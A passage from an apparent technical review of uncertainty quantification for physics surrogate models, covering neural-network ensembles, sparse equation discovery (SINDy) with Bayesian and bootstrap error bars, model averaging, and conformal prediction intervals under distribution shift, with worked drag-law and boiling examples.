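$$\text{average prediction error} \;-\; \frac{2\lambda}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<k}\lVert\theta_m-\theta_k\rVert^2$$

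The ordinary ensemble had no such term. A larger λ makes the heads differ more but can reduce accuracy inside the training range, so choosing λ by accuracy alone would set it to zero. Mouli and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the error on held-out data within 10% of the lowest error. The 10% limit is arbitrary, and it gives up some accuracy inside the training range for a better warning outside it.

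They report that DiverseNO's scores were 2 to 70 times better than those of the cheaper methods on the three main problems. The gap was smaller for a small shift in the porous-material problem, where DiverseNO scored 0.21 and the single network with a variance output scored 0.26 (lower is better). The full ensemble did worse than the single network in two tests where the current was much faster than in training, scoring 0.45 and 0.42 against 0.42 and 0.38. DiverseNO scored 0.25 and 0.27 in those tests.

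Mouli and colleagues also used the error bars to correct predictions that violated a conservation law. Suppose the heat in two cells must add up to 10 units, but a network predicts 4 and 7, with variances of 1 and 3. The correction removes the extra unit in proportion to the variances, giving 3.75 and 6.25. This works only if the variances indicate where the error is. In one porous-material test outside the training range, the correction reduced the ensemble's mean squared error by about a third, but for the single network with a variance output, it made the error 14 times larger.

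### What different training data add

Most deep ensembles train all their networks on the same data set, so their spread does not show how much the predictions would change with another. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured this change by training about 46,000 networks on two artificial problems with known solutions. For one problem, they trained networks from 15 starting points on each of 50 data sets.

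For each test case, the study estimated the error that 80% of the networks stayed below, first from the 15 networks trained on one data set and then from all 750. The two estimates differed by more than 10% in 11% of cases for Fourier neural operators and in about 65% of cases for two versions of DeepONet, another network design. The 15 networks usually gave a good estimate of the average error over all test cases, provided the training data described each solution in enough detail.

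These tests stayed within the training distribution, so extrapolation does not explain the differences. A discrepancy of 10% may not matter when the error is tiny, as it was for the Fourier networks. But an ensemble that varies only the initial weights can estimate a model's overall accuracy well and still give a poor estimate for the particular case an engineer needs. The bootstrap addresses part of this problem, but it gives each network fewer distinct data points.

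### A five-network ensemble at Mach 10

Roohi, Shoja-Sani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Rarefied Gas Dynamics with Physics-Enforced Neural Networks*, applied an ensemble to thin gas flowing past a cylinder. They trained five networks on simulations at Mach 5, 7 and 9 and tested them at eight other speeds, including Mach 9.5 and 10, which are outside the training range.

At Mach 10, the networks disagreed most at the shock wave, where the flow changes abruptly. Roohi and colleagues attribute this both to the difficulty of learning such sharp changes and to extrapolation. They mapped the disagreement only at Mach 10, so their results do not show whether it was larger than at a speed inside the training range. They also did not compare the disagreement with the actual error at each point.

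The average pressure error hardly changed, from 14.6% at Mach 6.5 to 14.75% at Mach 10, and the temperature error was about 4% at both. Mach 10 is only as far from the nearest training speed as Mach 6 and 8 are. The study is therefore good evidence that the surrogate can extrapolate slightly, but it does not test whether the spread would indicate a bad prediction.

### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble multiplies the cost of training, storage and prediction by the number of models:

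| Method | Training runs | Stored models | Evaluations per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of M networks | M | M | M |
| Dropout with S passes | 1 | 1 | S |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DiverseNO | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) points out that running an ensemble's networks in parallel saves time but not total computation. In one porous-material test, DiverseNO had a mean squared error 49 to 80% lower than an ensemble that used a similar amount of computation.

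How much the extra computation matters depends on the use. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) describes a network that predicts how quickly the hot plasma in a fusion device will drift up or down out of control. Training took 32 hours on one graphics processor. A prediction takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core, compared with about three minutes for the simulation. Running five such networks one after another would take about 175 milliseconds. That is still about 1,000 times faster than the simulation, but the delay could matter in a system that has to control the plasma in real time.

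Methods that need less computation do not reliably replace ensembles. In 2023, Tan, Urata and colleagues compared ensembles with three single-network methods for interatomic potentials, which model the forces between atoms. No method was best on every measure. A variance output worked only inside the training range. A method based on the density of learned features did better outside it, but ensembles were better overall at generalising and at keeping simulations stable. Tangsali and colleagues likewise found that the ranking of methods for car and aircraft surrogates changed with the data and the criterion.

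The networks for a boiling model with five inputs are small enough that an engineer can use dozens of them, so saving compute is a poor reason to accept the 35% uncertainty in a spread estimated from only five. Even five networks may require a lot of compute if the surrogate predicts the deformation of an entire car.

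## Error bars on equations discovered from data

Equation discovery produces a formula, which an ensemble of neural networks does not, so an engineer can check its units, compare it with known physics and see which term will dominate at high speed or pressure. Zacchei, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity SINDy*, say that such equations often extrapolate better than neural networks or Gaussian processes. That is plausible if the algorithm has found the right terms. But, as in the pendulum example, two equations can fit the same data almost equally well and give very different predictions elsewhere. Mohan Ram, Römer and Semaan (2021), in *Bayesian Dynamical System Identification with Unified Sparsity Priors and Model Uncertainty*, therefore separate uncertainty about the numbers in an equation, which is all that many error bars include, from uncertainty about which terms belong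 in it.

### How SINDy finds an equation

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, is a widely used method for systems that change over time. It has five steps:

1. Measure the state x, such as a position or a temperature, at many times.
2. Estimate how fast x is changing at each of those times.
3. List candidate terms, such as 1, x, x² and sin x, and calculate each one from the data. This list is the library.
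4. Fit the rates of change as a weighted sum of the candidate terms, using least squares.
5. Set every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero, refit the others, and repeat until the set of terms stops changing.

In symbols, the fit is

$$\dot{x} \approx \Theta(x)\,\xi$$

where Θ has one row per measurement and one column per candidate term, and ξ lists the coefficients, most of them zero.

Estimating the rates of change is difficult with noisy data. Suppose each reading has an error with standard deviation σ, and the readings are a time Δt apart. A rate calculated from the readings just before and just after has an error of

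$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\Delta t}$$

When a derivative is estimated by central differences from readings with noise σ = 0.01 and spacing Δt = 0.01, the noise in the derivative has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and sampling ten times as often makes it ten times larger. The usual remedy, the weak form, avoids differentiating the noisy readings by multiplying the equation by a smooth function and integrating over a short window. Fung, Fasel and Juniper (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Identification of Sparse Nonlinear Dynamics from Scarce and Noisy Data*, point out that this also smooths away rapid changes. A window usually needs at least 6 to 12 readings, so the method can miss changes that take less time than the window covers.

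Symbolic regression is more flexible because it builds whole expressions instead of choosing terms from a fixed list. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, surveyed work on its uncertainty and found only 18 relevant studies. They explain that the usual standard errors measure how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. These errors do not test whether a different equation would have been a better choice.

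### Refitting on resampled data

Repeating the search on many bootstrap samples is the simplest way to see how much the choice of equation depends on the data. In *Ensemble-SINDy*, Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2021) do this and record each term's inclusion probability, the share of refits in which its coefficient is not zero. In one test they ran 100 refits, averaged the coefficients and dropped every term with an inclusion probability below 0.6. Another version gives each refit a random selection of the library terms, which helps remove irrelevant terms first.

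The refits also give an error bar. For B refits with coefficients ξ₁ to ξ_B and average ξ̄, the epistemic variance of the predicted rate of change at a new state x is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{k=1}^{B}\big[\theta(x)\,(\xi_k-\bar\xi)\big]^2$$

where θ(x) lists the library terms at x. If the refits differ by 0.01 in the coefficient of x², their predictions differ by 0.01 at x = 1 and by 100 at x = 100, so the bar can widen very quickly outside the data. But if every refit sets that coefficient to zero, the term adds nothing to the bar at any distance.

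Fasel and colleagues tested the method on equations that describe how a quantity varies in space and time. They generated data from known equations, added noise, and compared a single fit with an ensemble, using the weak form for both:

| Equation | Noise level | Coefficient error, single fit | Coefficient error, ensemble | Right terms found, single fit | Right terms found, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
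| Korteweg–de Vries (shallow-water waves) | 100% | 27.5% | 4.0% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (flame fronts) | 100% | 29.5% | 24.7% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Reaction–diffusion | 20% | 77.7% | 7.1% | 0% | 99.5% |

On average, the ensemble tolerated 2.3 times as much noise as the single fit. It also recovered the standard predator–prey equations from 21 yearly counts of lynx and hare pelts. These results are good evidence that resampling helps find an equation whose terms are all in the library, but they do not measure how often the resulting intervals contain the true value outside the range of the data.

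### Priors that switch terms off

Bayesian versions of SINDy put the choice of terms into the prior. Hirsh, Barajas-Solano and Kutz (2021), in *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery*, tried two. The spike-and-slab prior gives every coefficient an on–off switch:

$$\xi_j = \lambda_j\,z_j, \qquad \lambda_j \in \{0,1\}, \qquad z_j \sim N(0, c^2)$$

If the switch λ is 0, the term is absent (the spike). If λ is 1, the coefficient is drawn from a broad normal distribution (the slab). The average of λ over the posterior is the term's inclusion probability. The horseshoe prior has no switches, which makes it easier to sample from. It pulls all the coefficients strongly towards zero, but its tails are heavy enough to let a few stay large.

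Hirsh and colleagues first used 50 artificial readings from the predator–prey equations, with noise of about 10%. With the spike-and-slab prior, the four true terms had inclusion probabilities of 1.00, and none of the eight false ones exceeded 0.36. Standard SINDy did not find the right equations. Results for the real lynx and hare counts were less clear. The four standard terms had probabilities of 0.85 or more, but a term in the square of the hare population, which the standard equations leave out, had 0.58. This term could represent crowding, but 21 years of data are too few to determine whether it belongs in the equations.

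In another test, on an oscillator that gradually loses energy, two equations remained plausible given the data. A true term with a small coefficient had an inclusion probability of 0.50, while a false term had 0.70. The two equations' forecasts hardly differed, and the later readings fell inside the 90% intervals. This is weak evidence about extrapolation because the oscillations die down, so the forecast covers later times but not larger movements, where the equations could diverge. When Hirsh and colleagues added prior knowledge of roughly how small two of the coefficients should be, the true term's probability rose to 1.00 and the false term's fell to 0.00.

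Sampling from such a posterior is slow. Gao, Fasel and colleagues (2023) report in *Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* that it took more than 12 hours for a predator–prey problem, compared with less than 20 seconds for Ensemble-SINDy. They also prove that the two methods' uncertainty estimates converge as the data grow, and that the ensemble then selects the right terms. The proof assumes that the true equation is in the library. It also concerns large samples, and selecting a term that barely affects the data may require a very large one.

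### A drag law that loses a term

A constructed example shows how much can depend on such a term. Suppose the true drag on an object at speed v is

$$F = v + 0.02\,v^2$$

Engineers take 100 readings at speeds spread evenly from 0 to 1, with a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.05. The library contains v and v². For a least-squares fit, the variance of the predicted drag is again the leverage times σ².

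The standard error of the quadratic coefficient comes out at about 0.045, more than twice its true value of 0.02. The estimate is therefore indistinguishable from zero, and the algorithm will usually drop the term. The table compares the two fitted laws, each with its average coefficients:

| Law | Drag at speed 1 | Drag at speed 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term only | 1.015 ± 0.009 | 51 ± 0.43 |
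| Both terms | 1.02 ± 0.014 | 100 ± 110 |
| Truth | 1.02 | 100 |

At speed 50, the linear law is wrong by 49, or about 114 of its standard errors. The standard error of 0.43 correctly describes how well the data determine the slope, provided that the law is linear. An error bar computed after choosing one equation leaves out the uncertainty of that choice, which is nearly all of the uncertainty in this example. The law with both terms has an error bar too wide for most purposes, but it correctly reflects how little the readings constrain drag at speed 50.

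The threshold is a separate source of error. With a threshold of 0.1, SINDy would drop the quadratic term in about 96% of repeated experiments. In most of the others it would keep the term with a coefficient at least five times too large, because only an overestimate can pass the threshold. Taking more readings at the same speeds would not help. With 2,000 readings the standard error would fall to 0.01, small enough to give weak evidence for the term, but the estimated coefficient would then be close to 0.02 and almost never pass the threshold. The result also depends on the units. If the engineers measured speed in multiples of 50, both true coefficients would be 50, far above the threshold. Fung and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping a term if it raises the probability of the data under the model, however small its coefficient.

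Resampling gives a warning only if the engineer keeps all the refits. Suppose the original data give an estimate of exactly 0.02. About 4% of the refits would then keep the quadratic term, and most of those would predict a drag of about 300 or more at speed 50. The full ensemble would have a large spread, but the final averaged equation would be the linear law, because an inclusion probability of 4% is far below the cutoff of 0.6.

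### Averaging over equations

Instead of choosing one equation, an engineer can keep several and weight them by how well the data support them. If equation k has weight w_k, predicts f_k and has a standard error s_k, the total variance around the weighted average f̄ is

$$\sum_k w_k\,s_k^2 + \sum_k w_k\,(f_k-\bar f)^2$$

A single equation leaves out the second sum. A common way to set the weights is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises each extra coefficient. If the quadratic estimate is again 0.02, the linear law gets about 90% of the weight and the law with both terms about 10%. The combined prediction at speed 50 is 56 ± 38. The 95% interval runs from about 26 to 174, which contains the true value of 100. But the 80% interval is only about 50 to 52, because the linear law has more than 80% of the weight. The warning therefore depends on the confidence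 level the engineer picks.

With large data sets, even this warning tends to disappear. For 3,200 measurements, an equation whose squared errors are 1% smaller gets nearly 10 million times the weight of a rival with the same number of coefficients. The number of possible equations is also a problem, because a library of p terms allows 2^p of them. That is four equations for the terms v and v², but about a million for 20 terms.

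Cham, Tama and Wang (2026), in *Know When the Equation Is Wrong*, measured how well averaging works outside the training range. They used 109 artificial problems about chemical reactions, populations, stressed materials and oscillators, each with 4,000 training points. A large language model proposed equations, and the software fitted and scored them and kept the best 24. The BIC weights collapsed as expected. The effective number of equations,

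$$\frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

had a median of 1.00, so the average was really a single equation. Cham and colleagues therefore flattened the weights until about eight equations counted, and used the disagreement between them to set the width of the interval at each point. They then scaled all the widths to fit the errors on held-out data from inside the training range.

For comparison, they made intervals of constant width around the same predictions. The table shows on how many of the 109 problems the nominal 90% intervals contained at least 88% of the true values outside the training range:

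| Source of the equations | Constant width | Width from disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cham and colleagues' search, with feedback on earlier fits | 58 | 100 |
| LLM-SR, an earlier language-model search | 58 | 94 |
| Ensemble-SINDy | 28 | 68 |

Constant-width intervals succeeded on 57 problems when they used only the best equation from LLM-SR, so keeping 24 equations made almost no difference until the error bars included the disagreement among them. Inside the training range, both kinds of interval had coverage close to 90%, so an ordinary test would not have shown which was better.

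This is the strongest evidence so far that disagreement between equations can warn of extrapolation, but it comes with no guarantee. Cham and colleagues treat the flattened weights as a practical measure of disagreement, not real probabilities, though they report that the results hardly changed over a broad range of settings. Even the best method missed the target on nine problems. Ensemble-SINDy missed it on 41, with average coverage of 76% (up from 37% with constant widths). One likely reason is that its library is fixed, so if the right function is missing, all the refits share the error.

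### Allowing for a wrong equation

A more direct approach is to assume from the start that the equation is wrong and to add a term for its error. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed this in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). In simplified form, their model of a measurement is

$$y = f(x,\theta) + \delta(x) + \varepsilon$$

where f is the equation, ε is the noise and δ, the model discrepancy, is the gap between the equation and reality at conditions x. They gave δ a Gaussian process prior, so the data can determine it where there are measurements.

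However, the data determine δ only within the tested range. In the drag example, the linear law is off by at most 0.005 at the tested speeds, a tenth of the noise. A discrepancy term fitted to those readings would be close to zero, but the real discrepancy at speed 50 is about 10,000 times as large. The error bar at that speed would depend almost entirely on the size and shape the engineer had assumed for δ.

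In *Learning about Physical Parameters* (2014), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan estimated the efficiency of a simple machine using a model that left out friction. Without a discrepancy term to represent the model's error, the estimate was wrong and its error bar too narrow, and more data narrowed the error bar further around a wrong value. Adding a discrepancy term with only vague assumptions did not make extrapolation reliable. They concluded that the method needs realistic prior information about how the model is wrong.

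Such information often concerns limiting behaviour. An engineer may know from fluid mechanics that drag at high speed grows roughly with the square of the speed, and would then keep the quadratic term whatever its estimated size. The 95% interval at speed 50 would run from about −116 to 316. If the engineer also required the coefficient to be positive, since this kind of drag cannot push an object forwards, the interval would be about 56 to 334. These two constraints rule out the linear law and the negative values, but the interval is still wide because the coefficient is unknown.

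None of these remedies can reveal a term missing from the library, because they work only with the terms and assumptions that the engineer supplies. Suppose the true drag also had a cubic term, 0.001v³. It would add 0.001 at speed 1, far too little to notice, and 125 at speed 50. Averaging over all four equations that the library allows would miss it, because none contains v³. Reuter and de Franca list the risk that the true model lies outside the search space as a separate kind of uncertainty. A discrepancy term could allow for the cubic error, but only if the engineer had already assumed an error of that size was possible.

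### Choosing the next measurement

If several equations fit equally well, the most useful new measurement is one where their predictions differ. In the drag example, one more reading at speed 5 would reduce the standard error of the quadratic coefficient from 0.045 to 0.003, and the standard error of the predicted drag at speed 50 from 110 to about 7. A hundred more readings at speeds between 0 and 1 would reduce the standard error of that prediction only to about 78.

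Larrañaga, Fasel and Brunton (2026), in *How Low Can You Go?*, automate this choice. They fit an Ensemble-SINDy model to a few readings, calculate its variance at many candidate starting states, run the next experiment from the state with the highest variance, and refit. They tested the procedure on the Lorenz system, a simplified, chaotic model of atmospheric convection, with 5% noise. It recovered the right equations from 100 readings in ten short runs and needed fewer readings than random selection did. It mostly chose starting states near the edge of the permitted region, away from the states where the system settles.

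A second example, the Hopf oscillator, shows why those states are informative. In the version they used, the system settles into a circle of radius 1, and its equation for the first variable is

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 - x_2 - x_1(x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² equals 1, so the last term cancels the first and leaves only −x₂. Readings from the circle alone cannot separate the linear terms from the cubic ones, so SINDy finds a linear law, as it does for drag at low speed. Readings from further inside and outside the circle reveal the cubic term.

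Larrañaga and colleagues also recovered two equations for quantities that vary in space and time, one from 24 points and the other from 100. In a laboratory, the method would reduce the number of points used in the fit but not the number that someone has to measure first, because it ranks candidate points using the rate of change at each one, which the software calculates from the complete data. The tests with starting states do not have this limitation, because the variance depends only on the refits and the candidate state.

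The method can also find only the terms in its library. If the library lacks a term, so does every refit, and their agreement gives an engineer no reason to measure where that term matters. An engineer who measures there anyway can still discover the problem. With the cubic term present, the drag at speed 50 would be 225, and no law with only linear and quadratic terms could fit that reading as well as the true drag at speeds such as 10 and 25.

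## Conformal prediction intervals

Bayesian and ensemble error bars depend on how much candidate models disagree, so they can be much too narrow when every candidate makes the same error. Conformal prediction uses measured errors instead. An engineer sets some measurements aside, checks how far off the trained model is on them, and makes the interval wide enough to include most of those errors. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered the method in the 1990s. It works with any model, however inaccurate, and needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But it assumes that the new case comes from the same conditions as the measurements set aside, which is often false outside the verified regime.

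### From measured errors to an interval

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has five steps:

1. Divide the data at random into a training set and a calibration set of n cases.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. Calculate the absolute error for each calibration case, which is the difference between the measured and predicted values without its sign.
4. Sort these errors and take the k-th smallest as the half-width q.
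5. For a new input, report the prediction plus or minus q.

For a target coverage of 1 − α, the position in the list is

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 calibration cases and a 95% target, k is 0.95 × 100, so the half-width is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.4 megawatts per square metre and the model predicts a critical heat flux of 3.0, the interval is 2.6 to 3.4.

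An engineer needs at least 19 cases for a finite 95% interval. With 18 cases, 0.95 × 19 is 18.05, which rounds up to 19, so the half-width would be the 19th smallest error. There are only 18 errors, so the interval is infinitely wide. With exactly 19 cases, the half-width is the largest error.

The calibration cases cannot also be used to train the model, which is a drawback when experiments are expensive. Full conformal prediction uses every case for both purposes, but it generally has to refit the model for every candidate value of the outcome.

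### The ranking argument

The proof assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, for example.

Suppose the 99 calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, and no two errors are equal. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors. If it is smaller than the 95th smallest calibration error, at most 94 calibration errors are below it, so its rank is 95 or lower. If it is larger, at least 95 are below it, so its rank is 96 or higher. The new outcome therefore falls inside the interval exactly when its error has one of the 95 lowest ranks, which has a probability of 95%. In general,

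$$P(\text{outcome inside interval}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives this proof and adds that the coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not much wider than necessary.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. A model that predicted 3.0 for every tube would have the same coverage as a good neural network, but its intervals would be far wider.

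### What the 95% averages over

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. For one particular set, the coverage on new cases may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent and ties have zero probability, this coverage follows a Beta distribution:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

| Calibration cases | Half-width | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that coverage is below 90% |
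|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest error | 4.8 points | 14% |
| 99 | 95th smallest error | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 999 | 950th smallest error | 0.7 points | Below 0.01% |

About 44% of calibration sets with 99 cases give coverage below 95%. That would not satisfy the 95/95 rule for reactors, which also requires 95% confidence that the coverage is at least 95%. To meet such a rule, the engineer would have to use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th with 99 cases, or the largest error with 59 cases, as in Wilks's method.

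The 95% coverage is also an average over operating conditions, and more calibration data do not change this. If very low flow is rare in the calibration set, the intervals can still miss every outcome at very low flow, as in the earlier example. An engineer can calibrate low flow separately, but this requires at least 19 low-flow cases.

### Intervals of varying width

The basic method gives every prediction the same half-width. To vary it, the engineer divides each calibration error by an estimate σ(x) of how large the error should be for that input:

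$$\text{score} = \frac{|y-\hat y(x)|}{\sigma(x)}, \qquad \text{interval} = \hat y(x) \pm q\,\sigma(x)$$

Here ŷ(x) is the prediction and q is the k-th smallest score. The estimate σ(x) can come from an ensemble's spread or from a second network trained to predict errors. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026), which studies a surrogate for fusion experiments, also describes a version based on an input's nearest neighbours. The ranking argument still applies if the engineer fixes σ(x) before calibration. Calibration rescales all the widths by the same factor, so it can correct error bars that are uniformly too narrow.

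Outside the calibration data, the interval widens only if σ(x) increases. An interval scaled by the spread of the five decision trees in the earlier example would have the same width at 18 megapascals as at 12, where the tests ended.

### The French study of critical heat flux

In *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA compared conformal intervals with intervals that a network learns during training. They used the public boiling data, but removed about 1,700 measurements because the water entered the tube at or above its boiling point or the source was unreliable. This left 22,872 measurements.

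For the conformal intervals, they trained one network and calibrated it on 300 cases, once with a constant interval width and once with a width set by a second network that predicts errors. For the learned intervals, they trained networks to output either a standard deviation or lower and upper limits. The target coverage was 95%, and the half-widths below are percentages of the prediction.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average half-width | Coverage on test data |
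|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, constant width | 10.1% | 31.4% | 93.1% |
| Conformal, varying width | 10.1% | 22.8% | 96.9% |
| Learned standard deviation | 10.8% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
| Learned limits | 10.1% | 19.2% below, 28.7% above | 96.0% |

The constant half-width was 302 kilowatts per square metre, which is 60% of the prediction when the predicted heat flux is 500 but only 2% when it is 15,000. Cazzola and colleagues attribute the coverage of 93.1% to this constant width. But chance is enough to explain a shortfall of two percentage points, because coverage with 300 calibration cases has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A constant width spreads the misses unevenly across conditions, but it does not lower the average coverage. Cazzola and colleagues also repeated the calibration 10,000 times with 100 cases each, and the coverages followed the expected Beta distribution.

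The learned intervals did well but had no coverage guarantee. Cazzola and colleagues discarded networks with a learned standard deviation if they missed the coverage target, so the 97.2% coverage partly reflects that selection. A variant of the learned limits that used separate output branches put the upper limit below the prediction in 598 cases.

Of the five inputs, only the outlet quality (roughly the vapour share of the flow) was clearly related to the relative width of the intervals. In the varying-width conformal method, half-widths were mostly below 40% of the prediction at negative qualities, where the water is still below its boiling point, and mostly below about 50% at qualities from 0 to 0.25. They rose above 100% in places between 0.25 and 0.5, and were moderate but scattered at higher qualities. The boiling limit changes from departure from nucleate boiling to dryout between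 0.25 and 0.5, where the learned intervals also widened.

Cazzola and colleagues argue that learning the uncertainty during training helps a network represent the physical regimes. But the conformal method detected the same transition without any change to the network that made the predictions, so the widening is weak evidence for that argument. The widening also doesn't show that the intervals would widen outside the data, because the transition lies well inside the tested range and the random split put measurements from every source in both the training and test sets.

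### Bands for whole fields

A surrogate for temperature or airflow predicts a value at every point of a grid, so an engineer has to decide whether 95% coverage should apply to individual points or to whole fields. The simplest approach is to pool the errors from all points of all calibration fields. The resulting band contains about 95% of point values on average, but it may miss most of one field while containing all of another. Using the largest error in each field as its score gives a band that contains the entire new field with 95% probability. That band can be very wide, because the point that is hardest to predict determines its width.

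Stent and Boullé (2026) offer a compromise in *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*. They divide the error at each point by an estimated error and use a percentile of these ratios within a field, for example the 90th, as the field's score. After calibration, the band contains at least 90% of the field with 95% probability. The band is narrower, but the 10% outside it could include the hottest spot, which matters most for a safety limit.

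A limit on the average error has a similar weakness. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (Millard, Lindemann and Baheri, 2025) calibrates the root-mean-square error over the whole field, relative to the size of the prediction. A temperature error of 50 °C in 1% of a wall, with no error elsewhere, gives a root-mean-square error of only 5 °C.

With either of these scores, each field counts as one calibration case, so eighteen simulations give no finite 95% band, even if each has a million grid points.

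Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, look for the design with the best result under the least favourable field in a conformal set of possible fields. They add a margin for fine detail that the surrogate does not resolve. Their optimiser does not choose the surrogate's input, so its search preserves exchangeability. This would not hold for an optimiser that feeds each new car shape into the surrogate, because it selects shapes for their predictions.

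### What a change of conditions costs

When conditions change, the new error is no longer equally likely to have any rank. The possible loss of coverage depends on the total variation distance d between the old and new distributions of cases. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

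One such event is that the new outcome falls inside its interval. Its probability is at least 1 − α under the calibration conditions, and changing the distribution can lower it by at most d. Millard and colleagues give the result in this form:

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-d$$

A distance of 0.3 therefore lowers a 95% guarantee to 65%. If the regimes do not overlap, d is 1 and the right-hand side is negative, so no guarantee remains.

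Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a more general bound that also applies to gradual drift and correlated measurements. Their distance dᵢ compares the whole sequence of cases with the same sequence after the new case and calibration case i have swapped places:

$$\text{loss of coverage} \le \frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights wᵢ are all 1 in the standard method. If every dᵢ is 0.3, the guarantee again falls from 95% to about 65%. But dᵢ can be larger than d. When the cases are independent and their own distributions differ by 0.3, dᵢ can be as high as 2 × 0.3 − 0.3², or 0.51. The simpler bound is therefore better when all the calibration cases come from one regime.

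These are worst-case bounds, so the coverage may fall by less or not at all. Barber and colleagues show that comparing the distributions of the errors is enough, and these can be similar even when the inputs are very different. But the engineer needs measurements from the new regime to make that comparison.

Suppose the relative errors of the boiling model from the DNBR example average zero in the calibration data and have a standard deviation of 6%. With many calibration cases, the 95% half-width is about 11.8% of the prediction. If the standard deviation in the new regime is 15%, the distance between the two error distributions is about 0.41, so the bound guarantees coverage of at least 54%. The actual coverage is 57%. If the standard deviation stays at 6% but the model overpredicts by 10% on average, the coverage is 62%. The half-width is 11.8% in every case, so a standard conformal interval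 does not by itself indicate extrapolation.

If conditions drift slowly, as when deposits build up on a heated surface, an engineer can give recent measurements more weight. Barber and colleagues tested such weights on Australian electricity data. The standard method's coverage dropped far below its 90% target for a substantial period, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it. But discounting old data too quickly leaves too few useful cases. If each case has 0.9 times the weight of the next more recent one, the weights add up to at most 9. A finite 95% interval needs a total of at least 19.

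### Weighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues deal with a different situation, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcome does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The method gives each calibration case a weight w(x), which is the probability density of its input in the new conditions divided by the density in the old ones. Each calibration error then counts as a share

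$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j} w(x_j)+w(x)}$$

of the total, where x is the new input. The half-width is the smallest error at which the accumulated shares reach 95%. The new case also has a share, which the method treats as an infinite error because its size is unknown. If this share exceeds 5%, the interval is infinitely wide.

A constructed example has 100 calibration cases, 90 at low pressure and 10 at high pressure. The effective sample size in the table is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

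| Share of new cases at high pressure | Weight, low pressure | Weight, high pressure | Effective sample size | Share of a new high-pressure case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 5 | 36 | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 | 9.1% |

When half the new cases are at high pressure, the 95% interval for a high-pressure case has a half-width equal to the largest error in the whole calibration set. When all the new cases are at high pressure, only ten calibration cases are relevant, which is too few to give a finite interval.

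Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aerofoils. They fitted a linear model and repeated the experiment 5,000 times with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage with standard intervals averaged 90.2% without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although it varied more from trial to trial because the effective sample was smaller. They had created the shift themselves, so they knew the exact weights.

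Even with exact weights, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) considers how far coverage can fall for a single set. In its example, the weight is about 21 in one small region and 0.99 elsewhere, so the region would contain about 0.05% of the old inputs and 1% of the new ones. Some bounds are then as loose as if the whole calibration set were 21 times smaller, although 99% of the new inputs lie outside that region.

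The method needs calibration data wherever the new inputs may lie. The public boiling data contain no tube wider than 16 mm, so no choice of weights gives a finite interval for a 30 mm tube. With exact weights, the infinite interval would at least be a clear warning. But engineers usually have to estimate the weights from a sample of new inputs, and the estimated weights can stay finite where the old and new data do not overlap, so the warning may not appear.

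Weighting also doesn't correct for a change that the inputs do not record, such as uneven heating. If the recorded inputs stay nearly the same, the weights are all close to 1 and the intervals hardly change, however inaccurate the model has become.

### Soft tissue at very large strains

*Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (Bahmani, 2026) shows what can happen when a conformal interval extends beyond its calibration data. The model predicts the stress in soft tissue from its deformation. One set of networks learns a lower limit on the stress and another learns an upper limit, both constrained to be physically admissible. The score is how far a measured stress falls outside these limits, or zero if it falls inside. Calibration then moves each limit outwards by a fixed amount, the k-th smallest score.

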